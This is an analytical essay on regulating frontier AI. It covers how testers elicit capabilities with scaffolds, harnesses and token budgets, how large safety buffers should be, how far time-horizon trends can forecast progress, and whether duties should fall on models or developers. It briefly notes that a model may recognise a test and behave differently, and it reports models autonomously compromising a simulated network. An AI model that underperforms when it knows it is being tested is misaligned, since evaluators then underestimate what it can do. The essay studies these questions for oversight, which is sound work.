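Critics can argue from the same fact that a pass means little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a system can do. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software vulnerability in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A law that made release depend on the first result would have relied on a test that understated the model's abilities, while imposing costs on the developer and giving the public a false sense of security.

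The critics' point weakens a decision to clear a model for release, but not a decision to hold one back. How much it weakens a clearance depends on how large a gain is still possible after testers have made a serious effort. In the vulnerability example, the first effort was poor, so the jump from 5% to 100% is stronger evidence of bad testing than of the limits of good testing.

### How testers bring out a model's abilities

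Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind thinks about the task. Testers should look for the capability that someone could reach with about as much post-training enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. In practice this involves several kinds of work:

- Testers use a version of the model without its safety training, or fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing. Anyone who obtains the weights can do the same cheaply.
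- They fine-tune it to follow instructions and use tools, if the developer hasn't already done so.
- They put it in the best scaffold they have, with a command line, a browser and some way to manage long tasks. If they have several scaffolds, they keep the highest score.
- They allow many attempts at each task and a large inference budget for each attempt.

Testers then read the transcripts of the failures, which METR recommends sorting by how easily somebody could fix them. An agent may fail because a bug cut off its instructions, or because it submitted an answer without checking it while most of its budget remained. A later user could fix such faults quickly, so testers should fix them and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept has no obvious fix. Testers should try to improve such reasoning on a separate set of practice tasks,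 but still count any failures that remain on the real test. The method is meant to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without requiring testers to do all of that work. METR presented it as informed guesswork that it had not yet validated.

A regulator also needs to know whether the testers tried hard enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, proposes that developers document their elicitation and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. The template also relies on the testers having identified every important reason why a model might underperform, which it leaves as an assumption "unsupported by evidence". One such reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, so the result may be too low however hard the testers try.

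### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much a competent outside team could improve an existing model. It gave agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server faults and questions that required browsing the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

METR first kept a basic scaffold and changed the model inside it. The version of GPT-4 that was only pre-trained completed 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent improved performance by about as much. METR then kept the post-trained GPT-4 and improved the scaffold. It rewrote the prompts, added tools, and used nearly 9,000 human ratings to train a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The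 success rate rose only to 38%, and the gain was not statistically significant.

The experiment gives some support to testing before release. Once a developer had trained a model to act as an agent, skilled outsiders struggled to add much more. A test early in development, before post-training, would have been nearly useless. However, the tasks were not dangerous. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, so someone with the weights might have gained more. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, so a tester could easily underestimate a model by choosing the wrong scaffold.

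METR's agents also stopped improving before they had used all 500,000 tokens, so METR would have learned little more from a larger budget. This plateau is now the most outdated part of the result.

### Cyber tasks with larger budgets

Two years later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, a hundred times METR's limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so a tester who stops at any given budget can expect further gains from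 the next doubling.

An attempt in these runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) later analysed runs on 71 AISI tasks in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each task would cost about $3,500 per model, which any developer able to pay for the model's training could afford. But all ten models the paper compared were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their final scores were only lower bounds on what they could do.

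This is partly because long tasks need far more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the attacks that worry regulators most. At an 80% success rate, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

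AISI also built two simulated networks for testing attacks that take many steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. The choice of model mattered more than the token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Its results were weaker on an industrial control system, where it completed fewer than two of seven steps on average.

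Results on one kind of task poorly predict results on another. McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks outside security. The models could keep submitting new answers, and software summarised their earlier work when it became too long. The table shows the average gain over the largest token budget that testers commonly used.

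| Benchmark | Common budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
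| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Models varied widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets testers already use for software. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold.

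AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, but only 9 when the models had to judge for themselves. An attacker on a real network gets this kind of feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone following instructions for growing a pathogen gets slow, ambiguous feedback, if any. The cyber results therefore justify larger budgets and buffers for cyber tests, but are much weaker evidence for making the same change to biological tests.

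Elicitation also depends on more than the token budget. On another set of security tasks, *AgentXploit* (2026) reports that more tokens raised a general coding agent's success rate by about 8 points, and that a purpose-built system with the same budget scored another 13 points higher. In tests of defensive work, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately chose simple, general methods, so a determined team could probably get better results with the same budget.

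### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the harness.

OpenAI had already explained why the harness mattered so much for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move in a game, the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. When the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. (The lower score of 7.8% that OpenAI also mentions is not for the public games, which is why the company could call the improvement a tripling.)

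Extra compute does not explain Astra's gain either. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the second harness on the games it solved in both. In the first harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort testers selected, and even the highest setting fell far short of the second harness's result. To find the missing capability, a regulator would have needed to change the harness rather than multiply the token budget.

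Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured something dangerous and a regulator had to choose a buffer from these results. A 30-point buffer would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 25 points but not Astra's gain of 37. Allowing for any score to double would have covered Astra, whose score rose by a factor of 1.6, but not Sol, whose score nearly tripled. Neither rule works for both models, even though they came from the same company and benefited from similar changes to the harness.

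However, testers could have anticipated Astra's gain without a buffer by switching on the settings that OpenAI already offered its customers. ARC Prize uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, which is a reasonable way to rank them. But a safety test has to establish what a customer or an attacker could do with a particular model, so testers should use at least the settings that the developer recommends. The example therefore strengthens the case for demanding elicitation.

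A gain from an outsider's scaffold after release would be harder to anticipate. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, claims that its harness raised the score of Claude Opus 5, a model already on the market, by about 70 percentage points, from 30.16% to 99.95%. The figure is the vendor's own, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to dangerous tasks. ARC Prize points out that its games are tightly bounded, always respond to a move in the same way, and have fixed goals. The player also sees the result of every move immediately, and the games are long enough for memory to matter. A cyberattack has some of these features, since it is long and digital and the attacker can quickly see whether a step worked. Making a biological weapon requires physical skill and materials that no harness provides.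 A better harness also does not by itself make a model comply with requests it has learned to refuse.

Regulators can correct for a weak test only if someone has recorded how the testers ran it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. These evaluations are part of the evidence lawmakers read to learn what AI can do, although they are not safety tests by AI companies.

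### How large a buffer, for how long and against whom

Testers could in principle continue until further effort stopped producing gains, but Shah and colleagues concede that this point may never come. There will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. A cautious developer could put in more good-quality effort than any attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this would probably be excessive and a poor use of resources. They leave the right amount as an open question.

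Regulators also face a legal difficulty, because a rule that requires "adequate" elicitation needs a standard that a developer can fail. AISI is trying to supply part of that standard by working on minimum informative budgets, which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped completing harder tasks as compute increases. Testers could use these budgets to decide when to stop adding tokens, but not when to stop looking for a better scaffold.

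The size of the buffer depends on which attacker the test assumes. A person with no special skill can pay for ten times as many tokens, but building a custom scaffold takes a capable engineering team, and unrestricted fine-tuning takes access to the weights. The buffer can therefore be smaller for an unskilled attacker than for a state that has stolen the model. This difference shrinks over time because amateurs can download scaffolds that experts have published. A test that assumes an unskilled attacker should still allow for the best methods that skilled people are likely to make public before the next test.

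The size of the buffer depends on how long it has to last. Shah and colleagues describe the existing practice of setting it in effective compute or in months, to give the developer time to prepare safeguards. If enhancements add r points a month, the next test is t months away and the safeguards take p months to prepare, the buffer has to be at least r × (t + p). If, for illustration, r and p are both 2, testing every three months requires a buffer of 10 points. Annual testing, as SB 1047 would have required, needs 28. Real gains may arrive all at once, for example with a new harness, so the developer also has to add an allowance for a sudden jump, which frequent testing doesn't reduce.

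Nobody has a well-established value of r for dangerous skills, and the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues calculated do not supply one.

Company policies do not fill this gap. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also want companies to update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

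The median score for the part of the review that covers risk thresholds was 17%. The review calculates that a company copying the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would still score only 39% on this part, the lowest of the four areas, compared with 75% for governance. The weakness is therefore shared across the companies reviewed. One explanation, from Stelling and colleagues, is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to develop methods for analysing AI risk.

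Many frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The scores are themselves limited because they involve subjective judgement, measure what companies have promised in writing, and compare a young industry with some very mature ones. A company may test more carefully than its framework requires, but outsiders cannot check a buffer it has never stated, so these documents give a regulator little basis for relying on one.

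### Retesting and open weights

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts, found that respondents agreed almost as strongly that companies should keep testing models for dangerous capabilities after deployment as that they should run such tests at all. Results since then make it easier to say what should trigger a repeat test. Possible triggers are a set date, a new version of the model, an increase in the available inference budget, or a public scaffold that clearly outperforms the one the testers used.

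AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows that test results can become outdated when a new version of a model keeps the same name. Anthropic gave the institute two successive checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different times. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the later checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

Retesting works best for a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers. The developer can test the model with the new scaffold, look for signs that customers have found a better method, cap the inference budget, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The buffer then has to cover only the gains that might arrive before the developer next tests the model and responds to the result. Retesting does not undo past harm, and it gives little protection if someone has stolen the weights. It also achieves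 nothing if the developer finds a problem and does not act on it, which is an argument for a legal duty to do so.

Anderljung and colleagues noted that once a model's weights are public, testing it again can only warn people. The buffer therefore has to cover every improvement made while the model remains useful.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why elicitation can't easily provide such a buffer. Its method uses a test team at least as dangerous as the people who might misuse the system. If the team can't cause the harm, the developer has grounds to think that the real users can't either. This requires the developer to specify who those users are and what methods they have. Once the weights are public, the test team would in effect have to match the whole machine-learning research community, including its future discoveries, which no company can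 arrange. Redwood Research suggests that developers forecast improvements and monitor them as they arrive. Monitoring can prompt the developer of a closed model to act, but with an open model it mainly gives governments and potential victims time to prepare.

The dilemma is therefore most serious for open-weight models, because the test before release is the last chance to prevent misuse and its results go out of date soonest. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the model closed for a period first, much as Anderljung and colleagues suggested restricting uncertain models for about a year. During that time customers and researchers will find some of the better scaffolds and prompts, so the developer can measure part of the gain that was previously unknown. The rest will stay uncertain, because some techniques require the weights and others will come from stronger models that don't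 exist yet. A regulator would still have to decide how much of that uncertainty to accept before allowing an irreversible release.

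## Whether smooth trends answer the worry about surprise

One reply to the capability-surprise argument is that regulators can forecast how fast capabilities will grow, which would let them work out how wide a safety buffer to require. Nobody can say which new scaffold or training method will work, but they all affect the same test scores, and the best models' scores have followed fairly regular upward trends for years. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, accordingly describe benchmarks that can track and forecast capabilities as a foundation of responsible governance.

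The reply combines three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

- The average trend in capability is smooth.
- Forecasters can predict the next model's score.
- Forecasters can predict when models will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted in 2023 that average performance improves smoothly. They worried that specific capabilities could appear unexpectedly, so a smooth trend in the average does not refute their concern.

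### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues, nearly all at METR, assembled 170 tasks, most in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster, takes a professional about eight hours.

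Software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

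Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, its curve implies a 20% success rate on five-hour tasks and about 94% on tasks of two and a half minutes. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon can therefore fail at some tasks that take a person less than an hour and succeed at some that take longer.

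Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon, h, against its release date, from GPT-2 (2 seconds) to o3 (110 minutes). On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

The length of a time horizon also depends on which people are timed. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. A horizon of one hour in contractors' time would be about 3 to 12 minutes in maintainers' time.

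The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

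### What one year of growth amounts to

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set to 228 tasks, raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old values for the earliest models. For models released since 2024, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89.

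The models had not changed, but on the new tasks the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks were an improvement, but that their difficulty was probably distributed a little differently than in the old ones.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI used METR's results to calculate its own doubling time for the 80% horizon, about four months for models since late 2024. The table applies each rate to a model with a 60-minute horizon.

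| Doubling time | Basis | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 3.4 hours | 12 hours |
| About 4 months | AISI's calculation, models since late 2024 | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 109 days | METR's original tasks, models since 2024 | 10 hours | 104 hours |
| 89 days | METR's revised tasks, models since 2024 | 17 hours | 295 hours |

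All four rates describe smooth exponential growth, yet the highest forecast is five times the lowest after one year and about 25 times after two. METR's revision alone raises the one-year forecast from 10 hours to 17.

Two later measurements allow a rough test of the doubling rates. In METR's revised figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. Doubling every 207 days would have produced a horizon of 150 minutes, doubling every four months about 280, and doubling every 89 days about 500. The four-month rate comes closest, but METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which excludes only the slowest rate's prediction.

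### Whether earlier data could have predicted the faster pace

There were signs of a faster trend by early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was well above the long-run line, and they estimated a doubling time of 143 days using models from 2024 alone. They had little confidence in this newer trend because it was based on seven frontier models. They expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029 if the long-run trend held, and most likely in 2027 if the newer trend did.

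Epoch AI's capabilities index, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score and shows a similar change over a wider range of tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds faster growth in the index from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is designed to detect one sudden break, and real change may be more gradual.

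The index has no natural unit. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares it to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions set the spacing of the points, so a straight line on the index doesn't show that AI gains equal amounts of useful or dangerous ability each year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real and what shape it had. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of capability, scored their predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. On three of the measures, including METR's horizons and Epoch AI's own index, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to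 three times as fast as the others.

Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth on the index since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The first jump came with OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6 when the previous record was 130.0, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the slower rate.

A forecaster in early 2024 could not have predicted the faster trend by extrapolation, because there were no reasoning models to fit it to. Predicting the change required knowing that a laboratory had made large-scale reinforcement learning work. After the change, simple extrapolation worked again, and Epoch AI describes progress at the frontier since September 2024 as linear.

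Reasoning training is the most likely cause of the acceleration, but Epoch AI cannot isolate its effect, because developers also spent more on inference compute and on reinforcement learning generally in the same few months. The record for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so nobody knows how fast they would have improved if companies had kept focusing on them. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. There was no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a change.

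The pace may have changed again since then. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on 11 weeks of work with company data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of Epoch AI's index 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance with research.

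The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

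METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, which is more troubling for regulators. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. A trend line drawn from public releases can therefore look smooth after the pace inside a company has changed. He also found it surprising that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

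### Predicting the next model

Even when the average trend holds, it is a poor guide to any single release. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each new record on Epoch AI's index beat the previous one by between 0.3 and 6 points. At the average rate of 14 points a year, those gains equal between about a week and five months of progress. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of 6.5 points, so the uncertainty in measuring a finished model is larger than any of the gains a forecaster would have had to predict.

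People who study these trends closely have misjudged them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calls software forecasts made a month earlier much too conservative. When those forecasts were made, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and spending on it could no longer grow so quickly.

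METR has lost much of its ability to check such predictions. It needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point of a logistic curve, and by January 2026 the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable and leaves models with such horizons out of the fit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend into the future, follows the same rule.

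METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to a year and a half of growth if horizons double every four months. A regulator who had forecast 30 hours, for example, could not tell from these figures whether the forecast was too high or too low.

### Predicting a dangerous skill

AISI's estimates of hacking ability offer a more direct test, because they track a skill that regulators fear. AISI uses METR's general approach with an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which is growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially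 exceeded both trends.

AISI had checked whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model. Omitting a single model changed it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the check covered only models AISI had already tested, so it could not show whether the next two would follow the same trend. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a new trend, partly because it had few tasks left that were hard enough to test them. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

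In December 2026 AISI reported results from a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no model had originally been expected to pass until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

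Performance changed abruptly between models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

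If AISI had counted intermediate steps, GPT-5.6 Sol might have appeared close to success, but a regulator would still have wanted to forecast when a model could take over the whole network.

The test does not show that these models could break into a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. These conditions limit what the test shows about real attacks, but they don't explain why the result came earlier than expected.

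Anyone following AISI's trend would have expected hacking ability to grow within months, but could not have predicted from it that models would begin doing original security research between one summer release and the next autumn release. Software trends are an even weaker guide to other dangers, since Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons can differ by a large factor between domains.

### What a regulator could do with a forecast

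Forecasts can still help a regulator decide when to test models. Suppose it wants to examine them before they reach a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and the best model today reaches 5 hours. Getting there takes three doublings, or about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, a year if it doubles every four months, and just under nine months if it doubles every 89 days. If safeguards take three months to prepare, a cautious regulator would plan for the fastest rate, finish its first test within six months and repeat the calculation with each new measurement.

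*The Customer Is the Builder* makes projections of this kind for tasks as long as a working year and gives a range for each date. The ranges account for uncertainty from the sample of models but not for uncertainty about METR's tasks, and the dates hold only if the trend continues. A regulator should therefore allow for more error than the published ranges suggest.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can give some warning. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that models could do tasks 80% of the time about two doublings after they could do them half the time. Two doublings took 14 months at the old rate and would take about eight at the four-month rate. The warning is useful for harms that require a reliable system. It is much less useful against an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught, because a 50% success rate is already enough.

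Regulators also need forecasts when they commission tests. A test that takes five months to build must suit the models that exist when it is finished, and if horizons double every four months, they will have more than doubled by then. Zero Energy was already out of date as a barrier on the day it was first used. Test builders would do better to design for models beyond the fastest plausible trend, and to examine a model's successors sooner if it lands well above the trend.

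If a regulator tests often enough, errors in the forecast matter less and it doesn't have to settle the dispute about which trend is right. With tests every three months and two months to prepare safeguards, the buffer has to cover growth in the time horizon of between 1.7 and 3.3 times, depending on which of METR's rates is right. With annual tests, the range is 4 to 28 times.

These calculations track the best model available at each date. They do not show how much an individual model will improve after its test, which is the concern of the revised capability-surprise argument. METR got some evidence on this when it changed its testing software alongside its January revision. On the same tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes in the old software to 78 in the new, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR thought the older scaffold had suited these two models slightly better. The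 differences are small compared with a year of progress at the frontier, but METR was only trying to reproduce its earlier results, so a later user trying to improve on them might find a larger difference.

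## Whether a rule should attach to the model, the system or the developer

Frequent testing helps only if somebody is required to do it, so a law has to specify who must test and what triggers the duty. SB 1047 tied its duties to individual models. When capability also depends on scaffolds, inference budgets and later training, lawmakers could instead tie those duties to the whole system people use, or to the company that builds the models.

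The trigger that determines whom a law covers need not match the scope of the duties it imposes. For example, a law can cover companies based on the models they have trained, then regulate everything risky that those companies do.

### Regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company. Ball had used o1 as evidence against compute thresholds in 2024, and he wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.

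Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Including planned spending means the statute can cover a newcomer before it finishes its first large model. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought five to ten American companies were working at the frontier.

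They left open which duties to impose, partly because they might disagree about them. A light version would require companies to disclose how they train and test models, watch for sabotage by insiders and monitor risky internal use. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. They also mention, without endorsing it, a much stricter system of licensing and continuous inspection, like the one governments apply to nuclear plants. Ball had worried in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that political pressure would lead a regulator of models to block many beneficial uses. A regulator with licensing power over companies would face the same pressure, so his worry counts against the strict versions of his own proposal.

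The disclosure duty shows how the approach differs from a rule about models. A covered company would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The duty would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

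A disclosure law that attaches to models has to define what counts as a new model. If every small change to the weights or scaffold counts, developers will be filing reports constantly, but the law won't cover an important new scaffold if only a large training run counts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubted that legislators could define training compute clearly for long. A definition would have to settle whether to count failed experimental runs and the computation of a model that keeps learning after release. The law would also have to settle whether a model trained below the threshold is covered if its developer used a covered model to discover its more efficient design. States might answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

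Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method from a company with poor security. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each far below any threshold. A developer might also own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological threats and a weaker model that has it, which could be dangerous together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates drugs product by product, but many financial institutions as institutions. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The comparison with banks fits a model on its developer's servers, which the developer can change at any time. It fits published weights less well, because the developer no longer controls them.

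### Keeping the model as the unit

Even under a company-wide rule, someone has to test a particular model in a particular configuration. If the law doesn't specify which model and configuration to test, the company chooses, and it could report honestly on the versions it tested while knowing little about the rest.

Release is also a clear point at which to demand evidence, which is why Anderljung and colleagues used it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's duty to disclose major decisions would cover most important releases. But if the law required test results before a company acted on such a decision, it would in effect be a pre-release rule. There is little alternative to a pre-release rule for models with open weights.

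*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a compute trigger on similar grounds. Training above a "risky threshold" would bring scrutiny and evaluations, and governments could make access to the latest chips conditional on taking part. Without such a rule, governments have often learned of a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them.

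A dangerous model may also come from a small company. Compute triggers already exempt most small developers, which CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023) counted as an advantage. A $1 billion spending trigger exempts many more. A company could rent the chips for 14 training runs of 10^26 operations in a year, at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million each, without reaching that trigger. Caputo also expected more companies to approach the frontier if pre-training stalled.

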